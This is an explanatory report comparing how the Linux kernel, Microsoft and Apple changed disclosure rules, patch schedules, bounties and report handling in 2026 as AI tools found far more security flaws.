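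The same fix caused Fragnesia. In *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Bonaccorso (2026) relays Kim's analysis that the change of 5 May accidentally opened another way to gain root, which stayed open for about nine days. A machine without the Dirty Frag fix did not have Fragnesia, but it was still vulnerable to Dirty Frag. The first patch for Fragnesia missed other ways of reaching the same mistake, and Kim advised people to keep the temporary workaround for Dirty Frag, which switched off the affected features. While reviewing the second version of the patch in public, another developer posted another variant, and a third version followed. This is good evidence for Torvalds's view that open discussion produces better fixes.

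### The rules for flaws found with AI

On 6 May, as the kernel's developers were dealing with Dirty Frag, Torvalds proposed that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should count as public. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true", because a few finders might have guided the tool so skilfully that nobody else would repeat the work. But he thought most people who believed they had done something exceptional had not. The security list had, for example, received three reports of the same flaw within two days.

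Torvalds merged the rule later that month, along with a description of the protections the kernel is meant to provide. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* explains that these include isolating users from one another and keeping each program's memory separate. They usually don't cover bugs that can be exploited only with excessive privileges, modified hardware, an obsolete kernel or an unrealistic laboratory setting. Distinguishing security bugs from others matters because most reports to the security list turn out to be about ordinary bugs.

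In late November Torvalds merged Tarreau's rewrite of the reporting instructions. The earlier text had told people who found flaws with AI to treat them as public, but its instructions on what to send where were scattered. Under the new procedure, as Help Net Security describes it, someone who finds a flaw with AI immediately sends the patch and a plain description to the public lists, leaving out how to exploit the flaw. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch. Flaws found without AI can still stay secret while the maintainers prepare a fix.

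*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that issues usually stay private for at most seven days. Maintainers are also likely to drop a report if its finder doesn't answer their questions within seven days. New finders must send a single report and wait for someone to confirm that it is in good shape before sending more, which should stop them from sending many unchecked AI reports at once.

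The document's reason for this is that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody", because others may already be working on an exploit. A patch sent privately also skips the automatic tests and AI review that public patches go through before anyone merges them, and it ends up on the public lists anyway.

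Other projects have reached the same conclusion. In April, Jeremy Stanley, another participant on oss-security, was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model. Coopersmith (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree, citing the domain name server programs BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS.

### Who benefits from a public fix

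Duplicate reports are the strongest support for the rule, but they are less common than "systematically" suggests. In May, Tarreau counted about one duplicate a day among the list's five to ten daily reports, so perhaps 10% to 20% of reports repeated another. OpenAI's October search also suggests that duplicates are less common. Ten days after it began, the main kernel code had fixes for only 2.6% of the suspected flaws, and some of those fixes came from OpenAI's own reports. However, OpenAI's model was more capable than the models most people could use, and some fixes for flaws that others had found may still have been in the queue.

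These figures count only people who report what they find, and attackers keep quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery is higher, perhaps much higher. Tarreau said criminals had probably been using such flaws for weeks or months, but gave no evidence. A better argument is that a capable criminal could repeat his experiment, in which a model running on his own computer searched the networking code for one class of bug and found a recently published flaw without any hints.

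In a message Tarreau quotes, Kroah-Hartman also argued that AI companies feed their models' output back into training, which would make any finding public. This argument is weak, because many business customers have contracts that forbid such training, and a model running on someone's own computer does not send its output to an AI company.

Joshua Peisach objected on the kernel list that public handling draws attention to a flaw that few people knew about. Dirty Frag supports this objection, because an outsider turned a public fix into an exploit in two days, and distributions usually need longer than that to build and test a kernel. Tarreau replied that keeping exploits private still slows unskilled attackers, who copy published exploits and, in his experience, do the most damage.

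For most flaws, though, the rule changes little for distributions. The old secrecy helped them only if the finder wrote to linux-distros, and most finders never did, so distributions usually saw the fix when everyone else did. But they have lost the chance of up to two weeks' warning about the worst flaws, the ones a careful finder would have reported there.

The way the kernel words its public fixes is harder to defend. Leaving exploit details out of the description only makes sense if attackers won't notice which change matters, but the case for fixing flaws in public is based on the assumption that attackers with AI notice nearly everything. If they do, the omission mostly keeps busy distribution staff from seeing which fixes matter, as it did with Copy Fail. A short private note to distributions saying "this one gives root" would give attackers no information, but Kroah-Hartman says the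 security team may not send one.

The rule also depends on finders saying that they used AI. A finder who wants secrecy can leave that out, and a flaw that someone found by hand may be just as easy for a model to find.

### Coping with the volume

Reports to the security list grew in two stages. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Tarreau said that the first rise, to about ten a week, was entirely due to worthless AI reports. The much larger rise in 2026 consisted mostly of correct reports, which meant more work because maintainers had to fix the bugs instead of discarding the reports. The team brought in more maintainers to help.

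Kernel developers have also started to use AI to catch mistakes before they get into the code. Sashiko, an AI tool created by Roman Gushchin, reads patches posted to the mailing lists and comments on possible bugs. According to its documentation, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on 1,000 recent kernel changes, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Developers had already identified and fixed these bugs, so the correct answers were known.

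Sashiko's documentation calls this "already above the human level" in some sense, because human reviewers missed every one of those bugs. The comparison is unfair because the test includes only bugs they missed, so they score zero by design. It leaves out the bugs they caught, some of which Sashiko might have missed, and the bugs nobody has found yet. Still, catching about half of the bugs that reviewers missed would be very useful, provided that developers don't have to read too many wrong comments.

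Estimates of Sashiko's error rate vary. According to its documentation, a limited manual check put false alarms within 20%, and most of those are debatable. Andrew Morton, who looks after memory management, wanted to make Sashiko part of the standard process and said that about 60% of its reviews found real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this is a rate per review rather than per comment (bexelbie, 2026, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*). If Sashiko writes ten reviews with five comments each, and six of the reviews contain one real bug each, the rate is 60% per review but 12% per comment, and the maintainer has to read all 50 comments.

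When LWN covered the dispute in the spring, Stoakes and David Hildenbrand, two developers in that area, found the tool too noisy to adopt. But pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, said that most of the developers he had talked to found the false alarms acceptable, and that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own sets of patches. In a reader's comment, *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) pointed out that a developer who acts on one of Sashiko's mistaken comments may add a new bug, which the 53.6% figure doesn't cover. Sashiko has stayed in use. By the time of the November rewrite it was reviewing patches on the public lists, which is now one of the stated reasons for sending fixes there.

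Deleting code is the easiest way to reduce the number of reports. Earlier in 2026 the maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an early digital telephone service. TechSpot reports that this code contained dozens of CVEs. Kroah-Hartman also removed a driver called vme_user after people using AI kept reporting bugs in it. Anyone who still has the hardware must stay on an older kernel or find another driver, but that seems reasonable for a driver almost nobody uses. For similar reasons, the reporting rules don't require private reports for bugs in files that nobody has changed for a year and that a single person maintains.

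Distributions have to send out more fixes too. Until 2023 Canonical prepared Ubuntu's kernel updates in three-week cycles, but urgent flaws interrupted them so often that Canonical struggled to deliver some fixes on time, according to its *Ubuntu Kernel 4/2 SRU Cycle Announcement*. In August 2023 it moved to a four-week cycle for ordinary updates, with security releases every two weeks, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. In September 2026 it announced a single two-week cycle for all kernel updates.

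The new cycle mostly speeds up the less urgent fixes, because the serious ones already had a two-week schedule. Copy Fail was rated "high" and should have qualified for the two-week schedule, but Ubuntu still did not have the fix four weeks after it entered the main kernel code. Choosing the right fixes probably matters as much as releasing them often.

Canonical also aims to give users a safe workaround, or tell them there isn't one, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public. This works well for a flaw like Copy Fail, which was announced with its own website. It is harder for flaws found with AI under the November rules, because they become public when somebody posts a patch with a dull description, and Canonical has to notice the patch before it can respond.

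## How Microsoft patches Windows

Microsoft still releases most Windows fixes once a month, on the second Tuesday, while Canonical now updates Ubuntu's kernel every two weeks. Microsoft owns the Windows code, so it checks the reports, writes the fixes and delivers them itself, with no distribution such as Ubuntu in between. It can also hold a finished fix until release day, which the Linux kernel's developers mostly refuse to do.

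### From a report to a finished fix

Outside researchers report Windows flaws to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). Microsoft pays for some of these reports through bounty programmes, which give finders a reason not to sell the flaw to a broker. Reports from Microsoft's own engineers go through the same steps as outside reports, according to MSRC's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026). AI agents help prioritise the reports, and automated tests help staff judge whether a flaw is real and how serious it is before it reaches the engineers.

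MSRC compares each flaw with its "bug bar", the standard for deciding which flaws need a fix. Microsoft said in May that it was not changing the bar. A lower bar would have raised the totals in the huge releases that began in July, even if no one had found more flaws.

Microsoft rates severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts 63 Critical flaws, 1,029 Important and one Moderate in the November release. With 94% of the flaws rated Important, the ratings give administrators little idea of where to start. The Moderate flaw, in the email program Outlook, was the only one that attackers were already using.

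Microsoft therefore also publishes an Exploitability Index, which forecasts how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. A more severe flaw can be less likely to be exploited. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) gives a flaw in the Windows networking code a severity score of 9.6 and the label "Exploitation Unlikely", while a kernel flaw that scores only 7.8 is labeled "Exploitation More Likely". In July, Microsoft expected attackers to exploit 44 of 575 flaws within 30 days, according to Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* (2026). Sophos' *A heap of overflow in August's Patch Tuesday haul* (2026) gives 35 of 421 for August. These flaws, about 8% of each month's total, are a much more useful starting list than everything marked Important.

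Next, Windows engineers prepare and test the fix. A security fix can break a program that relied on the old behaviour, so Microsoft runs compatibility tests and also has selected customers try updates before release through the Security Update Validation Program. If a fault still gets through, the Known Issue Rollback feature can undo the change that caused it and leave the rest of the update in place, according to Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026).

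Customers can do some testing before Patch Tuesday. In the fourth week of each month, Microsoft offers an optional preview of the next update, with new features and repairs but no new security fixes. October's preview broke some remote desktop connections, and November's update repaired them, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026). But October's main update also stopped some people from adding office printers, a problem customers discovered in the finished release. The preview can't reveal problems caused by new security fixes because it doesn't include them.

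### One Tuesday a month

Microsoft started Patch Tuesday in October 2003, weeks after Geer and colleagues had complained about its constant patches. By Patch Tuesday's twentieth anniversary, Windows had 1.4 billion monthly active devices, according to Maruccia's *Microsoft reflects on 20 years of Windows Patch Tuesday*. A fixed release date lets the people who look after those machines plan their work. A hospital, for example, can book staff, test machines and a night for restarts weeks ahead.

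Finished fixes wait for the next monthly release. Second Tuesdays are four or five weeks apart, so a fix completed at a random time waits about 15 days on average and nearly five weeks at most. A fix ready on 9 September 2026 would have missed that month's release by a day and reached customers on 13 October.

The wait does users little harm while nobody else knows about the flaw, but AI has made rediscovery more likely. The new 30-day deadlines can also leave Microsoft little time to get a fix into a monthly release. If someone reported a flaw on 3 November 2026 with a 30-day deadline, they would publish it on 3 December. Microsoft would have one week to get a fix into the 10 November release, because the next release is not due until 8 December. Anthropic's 14-day extension would let Microsoft wait for the December release, but Project Zero's fixed deadline generally would not.

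### Emergency releases and early warnings

Microsoft can release a fix "out-of-band", meaning outside the monthly schedule. It keeps these releases for urgent cases, but in May it told customers to expect more of them as more flaws are discovered. Each one reduces the predictability that Patch Tuesday gives administrators.

A researcher who is angry with Microsoft can also publish a flaw just after Patch Tuesday, when the next regular release is furthest away. In spring 2026 a researcher published a series of flaws in Windows and related products without giving Microsoft time to fix them. Microsoft (2026) listed six, and condemned the release of working demonstrations for flaws that had no patch. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reported that a seventh appeared within hours of the June Patch Tuesday and gave a way to take full control of a computer through Defender, Microsoft's antivirus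 program. The timing may not have been deliberate, but Microsoft then had to wait four or five weeks for the next regular release or arrange an emergency one.

Microsoft's response caused a second dispute. The company said that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against people who use such flaws and those who enable them. Rapid7 reports that several well-known figures in the field worried this would scare off researchers who report flaws properly. Microsoft then said that it would accept reports from anyone, whatever their past dealings with the company, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft Says It Won't Pursue Security Researchers After Nightmare-Eclipse Backlash*. It had good reason to back down, because outsiders helped to find the flaws under attack in both October and November. Microsoft's credits for both name Benoît Sevens, who used Anthropic's Claude.

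Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft also privately gives antivirus companies and similar firms technical details of vulnerabilities, so that their products can block attacks while customers are still installing the patch. Some members receive the details before Patch Tuesday. The details would also help an attacker, so the programme depends on every member keeping them secret.

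That trust came into question in July 2025, when attackers began using flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before Microsoft released its first patches for them. Microsoft looked into whether a MAPP member had leaked the details. In August it stopped sending demonstration code to members in countries that make companies report flaws to the government, including China, and gave them written descriptions instead. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, because a researcher had shown the SharePoint attack at a hacking contest in May, so others knew where to look. Microsoft had expelled a Chinese firm from the programme over a leak in 2012.

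### How many flaws Microsoft fixes

Microsoft publishes a list of CVEs with each monthly release. The table uses Microsoft's own totals for all products from June to November 2026 and for Windows alone from July to November. The totals for June to September come from the June guide and Microsoft's *July 2026 Security Updates* (2026), *August 2026 Security Updates* (2026) and *September 2026 Security Updates* (2026). The October totals come from Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total* (2026), and the November totals from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026). Most other figures come from the news site ITHome, which lists flaws in all products using BleepingComputer's counts (ITHome, 2026) and separately lists those in Windows (ITHome, 2026). The December 2025 figure comes from 3L3C's *Microsoft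 Patch Tuesday*, a weaker source.

| Month | All products, 2025 | All products, 2026 | Windows only, 2025 | Windows only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 159 | 112 | 132 | 93 |
| February | 63 | 59 | 37 | 32 |
| March | 57 | 83 | 37 | 48 |
| April | 126 | 165 | 90 | 131 |
| May | 78 | 137 | 44 | 66 |
| June | 66 | 219 | 44 | 120 |
| July | 130 | 622 | 103 | 416 |
| August | 111 | 421 | 67 | 236 |
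| September | 86 | 974 | 58 | 723 |
| October | 172 | 1,413 | 134 | 1,102 |
| **January to October** | **1,048** | **4,205** | **746** | **2,967** |
| November | 63 | 1,094 | – | 726 |
| December | 56 | – | – | – |

In the first ten months of 2026, Microsoft fixed about four times as many flaws as in 2025, both in total and in Windows. Nearly all of the rise came after June. Microsoft fixed 28% more Windows flaws in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but almost seven times as many from July to October. The timing fits Microsoft's use of MDASH, which was part of its engineering work on Windows, Azure and login systems by June, according to TechInformed (2026).

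Other sources give different totals, mostly because they disagree about what to count. Microsoft's browser, Edge, uses Google's Chromium code, so a flaw in Chromium is also a flaw in Edge. Google finds and fixes most of these flaws, and Microsoft republishes them. Some totals include all of them, some only part, and some none. Totals also differ on whether they include flaws in cloud services, which Microsoft usually repairs without customers having to do anything. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025) left out cloud and third-party flaws and counted 157, while TripleHelix's *Microsoft Security Update Summary(s) for October 2025* (2025) recorded 175 on Microsoft's own list for that month. Some totals also leave out flaws that Microsoft fixed earlier in the month.

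These choices explain why the November figures differ. BleepingComputer's total of 1,235 consists of 1,093 flaws plus 142 in Edge, and leaves out 108 that Microsoft had fixed earlier in the month. Lambert (2026), in *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook*, added 165 Chromium flaws to Microsoft's 1,094 and subtracted 19 in Azure and open-source software to reach 1,240. The totals of 1,093 and 1,094 differ because Microsoft gave severity ratings to one flaw fewer than it listed. October's total was higher than November's by every count, although Infosecurity Magazine (2026) called November a record month.

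The July and August figures conflict more. For July, Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives 570, Sophos gives 575 and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft ha corretto oltre 1.400 vulnerabilità in un mese* (2026) gives 663. Microsoft's guide lists 622, or 576 without the 46 in Edge, so the two lower figures evidently leave out the browser. For August, Punto Informatico gives 457, Tenable's *Microsoft's August 2026 Patch Tuesday addresses 398 CVEs (CVE-2026-68820)* (2026) gives 398 and the guide lists 421. Schneier's figure of about 620 for August appears to be July's total.

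Sources also differ on the total for 2025. The monthly figures in the table add up to 1,167, while *2026 Microsoft Vulnerabilities Report* (Sivesind, 2026) quotes 1,273 from the security company BeyondTrust. Both totals are lower than the figure for October 2026 alone.

### What Microsoft has changed

Microsoft now uses MDASH in ordinary Windows development. It is also building tools that write a fix and test it from start to finish. AI suggests a change that matches the surrounding code, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and picks the tests the change is most likely to fail. Engineers review the code and make the final decision, according to Punto Informatico's *Windows 11*.

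Microsoft's October release fixed 1,102 Windows flaws, or about 44 for each of the 25 working days since the September release. A year earlier the figure was about five. This is only a rough guide to the reviewers' workload, because one change can fix several flaws and work on many fixes must have started before September. Only a few of the many Windows engineers know any one old component well, and they have to judge whether a plausible AI-written change is correct. Punto Informatico noted in October that nobody outside Microsoft knew whether the company had enlarged the team that checks patches.

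To help customers cope with long lists, Microsoft has begun to sort flaws into "risk cohorts" based on the part of a computer system they affect. Cybernews lists 15 cohorts for October, covering 1,118 of the 1,413 flaws. For example, 76 were in the servers that give out network names and addresses, 45 were in software for running virtual machines, and 24 were in the systems that manage an organisation's accounts. Microsoft calls the cohorts an experiment and says customers still need to patch every flaw.

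Windows updates are cumulative, so each version of Windows gets one package with all the fixes so far. An administrator can't install the 24 account fixes and leave out the 136 for file storage, but the groups still help in deciding which machines to update first. An organisation could start with its account servers, where an intruder could do the most damage, and update its meeting-room computers later.

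Hotpatching addresses another cause of delay, the need to restart. Windows normally starts using updated system files only after a restart, so a computer can have a patch on its disk and still be open to attack. A hotpatch changes the code already running in memory, so it takes effect immediately. Microsoft offers hotpatches for managed business computers and some servers. The November release included them for recent versions of Windows 11 and for Windows Server 2025, according to Mynavi News.

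Computers that use hotpatching still have to restart every few months to install a full "baseline" update, which later hotpatches build on. November was a baseline month for one edition of Windows Server 2022, so its administrators had to plan a restart. The update software also has flaws of its own. In September, attackers were already using one in the Windows update system to gain higher permissions, according to Microsoft's list for that month.

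In July Microsoft also changed its advice on how long businesses should wait before installing updates. Many wait a week or more in case one breaks something. Jeremy Chapman, a Microsoft director, told administrators to delay updates for less than three days, force installation within a day after that, and let users put off the restart for at most two days, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). An organisation that used all the allowed time would finish in just under six days. The usual schedule in Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, had forced the restart on day 11, according to OKdiario's *Más de 1.100 fallos en un solo parche de Windows* (2026). In an Anthropic test that OKdiario describes, Claude Mythos Preview took less than a day to turn published Windows patches into complete attacks, so even six days may be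 slow.

### Safer software and harder work

Nuno Costa, who runs Windows update delivery, argued in November that the rising totals don't mean Windows has become less secure. He said the flaws were already there, and that AI has helped Microsoft find and remove them before attackers could. The unchanged bug bar supports this, and so does the timing of the rise, since Windows did not suddenly gain a thousand new flaws in September.

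The number of flaws under attack on release day has not risen with the totals either. It was two in July, one in August, two in September, and one each in October and November. But Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, warned against reading this as a drop in attacks. According to Otto, Childs thinks attackers are using fewer zero-days because AI is better at working out a flaw from its patch than at finding one in closed software. If so, a large release makes computers that get the update quickly safer, but temporarily puts the others at greater risk, because attackers have learned about hundreds of flaws still open on them. In August, fewer than half of the business computers in a Microsoft sample had the patch after two weeks.

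Administrators complain mostly about the workload. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported a survey by the security company Socura in which 22% of British heads of security said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. Security companies have an interest in publicising such results, but Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells software for managing updates, also told Krebs on Security (2026) that large companies' security teams can easily feel overwhelmed.

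Microsoft can fairly answer part of this by saying that administrators install updates, not CVEs, and that the number of updates has hardly changed. In July it fixed 416 Windows flaws with 35 updates, and in September it fixed 723 with 32. Each computer still needed only one of those updates. For an administrator whose job is to install the update and restart the machine, September was no more work than a month with few fixes.

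Testing is different, because every extra fix is another chance to break something. If each fix has a probability *p* of causing a fault that customers notice, and the faults are independent, a release with *n* fixes causes at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is one in a thousand and each flaw needs its own fix, the chance of at least one fault is about 6% for the 58 Windows fixes of September 2025 and just over half for the 723 of September 2026. To keep the risk at 6%, Microsoft would have to cut *p* to about a twelfth of its value. AI testing may make fixes more reliable, but probably not by that much in one year.

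The autumn releases caused trouble. Microsoft had to release an emergency patch to fix what September's updates had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). October's updates caused the printer fault. In November, Microsoft deliberately made Windows check signed scripts more strictly, and IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November* (2026) warned that administrators might have to save old scripts in a new format and sign them again.

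So administrators who follow the three-day advice test less, even though each release has more in it that could go wrong. The advice is still sensible for ordinary office laptops, since a broken printer does less harm than an intruder. An organisation can also update in stages, starting with a small group of computers and stopping if they fail, which Autopatch does automatically. The advice is much harder to follow for a computer that runs a factory line or a hospital scanner, where a fault could stop production or delay treatment. Microsoft's *Deploy Windows 11 updates to counter AI-discovered threats* recommends the shorter schedule only for devices where customers "can afford to tighten deployment timelines".

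## How Apple patches macOS and iOS

Apple makes the iPhone and the Mac, writes their operating systems and runs the service that updates them. Microsoft makes Windows but not most of the computers that run it, and in many businesses an administrator decides when to install a Windows update. iPhone owners get updates directly from Apple on the day they come out. Apple has no equivalent of Patch Tuesday and can release a fix on any day, but it publishes much less than Microsoft about what each fix repairs.

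### Private reports and short notices

Finders report flaws to Apple through a web portal and include the steps needed to reproduce them. The portal later shows whether Apple has reviewed the report, assessed the flaw's effect and fixed it. Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. Finders who publish before the fix is out lose any reward, so a team with a fixed disclosure deadline forfeits the money if Apple misses it. Apple doesn't confirm that a flaw exists until it has released a patch.

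Apple then publishes a list of the flaws it has fixed. Each entry names the component, the affected devices, the CVE number and usually who found the flaw, then describes the effect in one sentence and the fix in another. In a typical kernel entry in *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026), Apple writes that an app might crash the system or write kernel memory, and that it fixed this with "improved input sanitization". Apple gives no severity score and no forecast of how likely a flaw is to be exploited, as Microsoft does in its Exploitability Index.

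Outsiders have to guess which fixes matter most. Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) does so partly from the finders' names. One kernel flaw looked serious partly because Hyunwoo Kim, who also found Dirty Frag in Linux, had reported it. Researchers at STAR Labs, Positive Technologies and Baidu reported another. A finder's reputation is a weaker clue now that AI tools help unknown people find kernel flaws.

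Apple also adds flaws to its lists after publication. When it updated iPhones and Macs on 17 August, Al Bayan's *آبل تطلق تحديثاً عاجلاً لإصلاح 29 ثغرة في «آيفون» و«ماك»* counted 29 fixed flaws. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6.1 and iPadOS 26.6.1* (2026) now lists 35 for iOS alone, five of them marked as added four weeks later. Someone who used the August list to judge the update's urgency would have missed those five, which include a kernel-memory flaw.

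### Who gets the fixes

The June update, iOS 26.5.2, was available for the iPhone 11, released in 2019, and all later iPhones. On 7 June, almost nine months after its release, iOS 26 was on 79% of all iPhones and 86% of those introduced in the last four years, according to Apple's figures in MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). Of all iPhones, 14% ran iOS 18 and 7% ran an older version, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026).

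These figures cover devices that used the App Store that day, and a phone on the first version of iOS 26 counts the same as one with the latest patch. The figures show that most owners eventually move to the new system, but not how quickly they get security fixes.

Users of older versions get fixes later, and sometimes it is unclear whether they get them at all. Apple released iOS 18.7.7 on 24 March 2026 and offered it to more devices a week later to protect them from web attacks called DarkSword, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026).

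On 28 September, Apple fixed a flaw in Core Graphics, the component that draws images and PDFs, in iOS 26 and two versions of macOS, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026). Apple knew of a report that someone had used the flaw against specific people. Phones with iOS 27 were already safe, according to SlashGear's *The Latest iOS 26 Update Blocks A Serious Security Threat*. The fix for iOS 18 arrived about four weeks later (Kovacs, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*, 2026), so the flaw was public but unpatched on the oldest phones until then.

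In August Apple updated iOS 18 but did not release matching updates for the two older versions of macOS, Sequoia and Sonoma. It is unclear from Apple's notices whether those Macs were exposed, because the older code may not have contained the flaws. It is also unclear whether people who stayed on iOS 26 in September were exposed. iOS 26.7 had 80 fixes, according to iLounge's *Bug Fixes in iOS 27*, while iOS 27 had 126, according to Ofonagoro's *iOS 27 Fixes 126 Security Flaws, Including 20 Kernel Issues* (2026). Some of the difference may be fixes that iOS 26 already had.

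### Apple's releases from June to October 2026

Until June, Apple usually saved security fixes for the next version of iOS unless it learned that attackers were using a flaw. Developers and other testers got that version first, with the fixes included, so anyone could compare it with the public version and look for what had changed. Microsoft leaves new security fixes out of its monthly previews.

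On 29 June Apple released iOS 26.5.2 with fixes it had planned for iOS 26.6, which came out four weeks later. Apple told Reuters (Satter) that AI had sped up the development of hacking tools, so it needed to shorten the time between a fix first becoming public and reaching customers. It had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws. On 17 August it again released fixes early, this time from the iOS 27 test versions.

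The table lists the main releases. Their totals cover different sets of products. The July total comes from SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026).

| Date | Release | Flaws fixed | Notable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | iOS and macOS 26.5.2 | 37 | Fixes brought forward from 26.6 |
| 27 July | iOS and macOS 26.6, plus older versions | 187 | Many credits for AI tools |
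| 6 August | macOS 26.6.1, plus two older versions | 1 | Emergency repair of Screen Sharing |
| 17 August | iOS 26.6.1 and a macOS update | 29 at release | Fixes brought forward from iOS 27 |
| September | iOS 27 | 126 | 20 of the flaws were in the kernel |
| 28 September | iOS 26.7.1, macOS 26.7.1 and 15.8.1 | At least 1 | A flaw used in targeted attacks |
| Late October | iOS and macOS 27.2 | 286 | Apple's largest total here |

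October's 286 is about a quarter of Microsoft's Windows total for that month, but Apple probably leaves out most of what its own engineers find. All but two of the 37 flaws in the June notice had an outside finder. Apple was among the first companies with access to Mythos Preview, and MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that AI has helped Apple find a huge number of bugs. If so, Apple seems to list few of them publicly.

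AI tools appear throughout the credits. The June notice lists OpenAI's Codex Security, Anthropic's Claude and GLM, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The July credits also included two kernel flaws found with Xint Code, which had found Copy Fail in Linux. Codex Security was credited with nine of the 29 flaws counted on 17 August. The true share of flaws found with AI is higher, because many finders don't mention their tools. For example, Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits a founder of the start-up Bynario for a flaw that the company found with GPT-5.5, but doesn't mention the model.

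The same notice contains some of the clearest public evidence that different people independently find the same flaws. Apple credits 20 people, some of them in teams, with finding one kernel flaw, and 19 with finding another. Both flaws could let an app crash the machine. These are extreme cases, since most entries name only one or two finders, but Apple's staff still had to read all the duplicate reports.

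The July notice left out the most serious fix in the update. Screen Sharing lets someone see and control a Mac from another computer. According to Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords*, a researcher who posts as osxreverser had found a flaw that let anyone who could reach Screen Sharing over a network take full control of the Mac without a password. The researcher never told Apple. The July update fixed the flaw, but Apple gave it no CVE and has never said whether it knew what it had fixed. Two days later osxreverser published a demonstration and complained that Apple's notice had missed the point. On 6 August Apple released an emergency update for a second flaw that also let attackers in without a password. An earlier scan by osxreverser had found about 40,000 Macs with Screen Sharing reachable from the internet.

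Mac owners who put off the July update had no way of knowing how much it mattered, but attackers depended less on Apple's description. The security company Calif used an AI agent to compare the versions before and after each update and had working exploits for both flaws in about four hours. The Next Web's *An AI agent built a working exploit for this macOS flaw* reports, citing the Dutch cyber agency, that attackers used the second flaw to install cryptocurrency miners on unpatched Macs.

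### Rewards and Target Flags

Apple pays for flaws that people report privately. Before bonuses, the top reward is $2 million, for an attack that arrives over a network, reaches the kernel and needs no action from the user. An attack that requires the user to do something earns up to $1 million. Apple adds 50% for some flaws in test versions and 100% for getting past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with tighter restrictions for people at risk of targeted spyware. With bonuses, a reward can exceed $5 million.

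Apple's top reward comes close to what the broker Crowdfense advertises for a zero-click iPhone chain only when bonuses are included. Most rewards are far smaller. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025), an average of roughly $44,000 each.

Apple (2025) announced Target Flags, which let researchers prove objectively what an attack can do. A flag is a value that Apple places in a protected part of the system, such as the kernel. Researchers who capture the flag include it in their report as proof that their attack got that far. Target Flags work much like the root test in OpenAI's Linux search.

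A flag doesn't show how the attacker reached it, so Apple also asks for the program used to reach it, and it rejects attempts to guess flags by trying many values. Some kinds of flaw have no flag. It is unclear how much work flags save Apple's staff. 9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2026) says that software can validate these reports without a human reviewer, but under Apple's rules an engineer confirms each report before payment. Researchers who submit flags benefit either way, because Apple pays them once it has confirmed the report, while others wait for payment until the flaw is fixed.

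In December 2025 Apple cut its rewards for more ordinary Mac flaws. The reward for completely bypassing the system that asks users before an app reads private data fell from $30,500 to $5,000. Apple also halved the reward for escaping the restrictions on a Mac app, to $5,000. Csaba Fitzl, a Mac security researcher at the company Iru, warned that fewer people would study the Mac and that more of those who found flaws would sell them on the black market. 9to5Mac's columnist later interpreted the cuts as Apple preparing for a flood of flaw reports produced with AI, since AI finds many flaws of this kind. The timing fits that explanation, but it did not come from Apple.

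Apple's rules now also exclude issues that AI discovered and nobody properly validated. Apple may stop processing reports for 180 days from people who repeatedly send invalid ones, and may permanently remove anyone it has paused more than twice.

### The cap on reports

In June 2026 Apple also limited the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days before filing more, unless Apple grants them a higher quota. Apple has not disclosed the limit, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Few people knew about the limit until the Financial Times reported in early August on how it affected Bynario.

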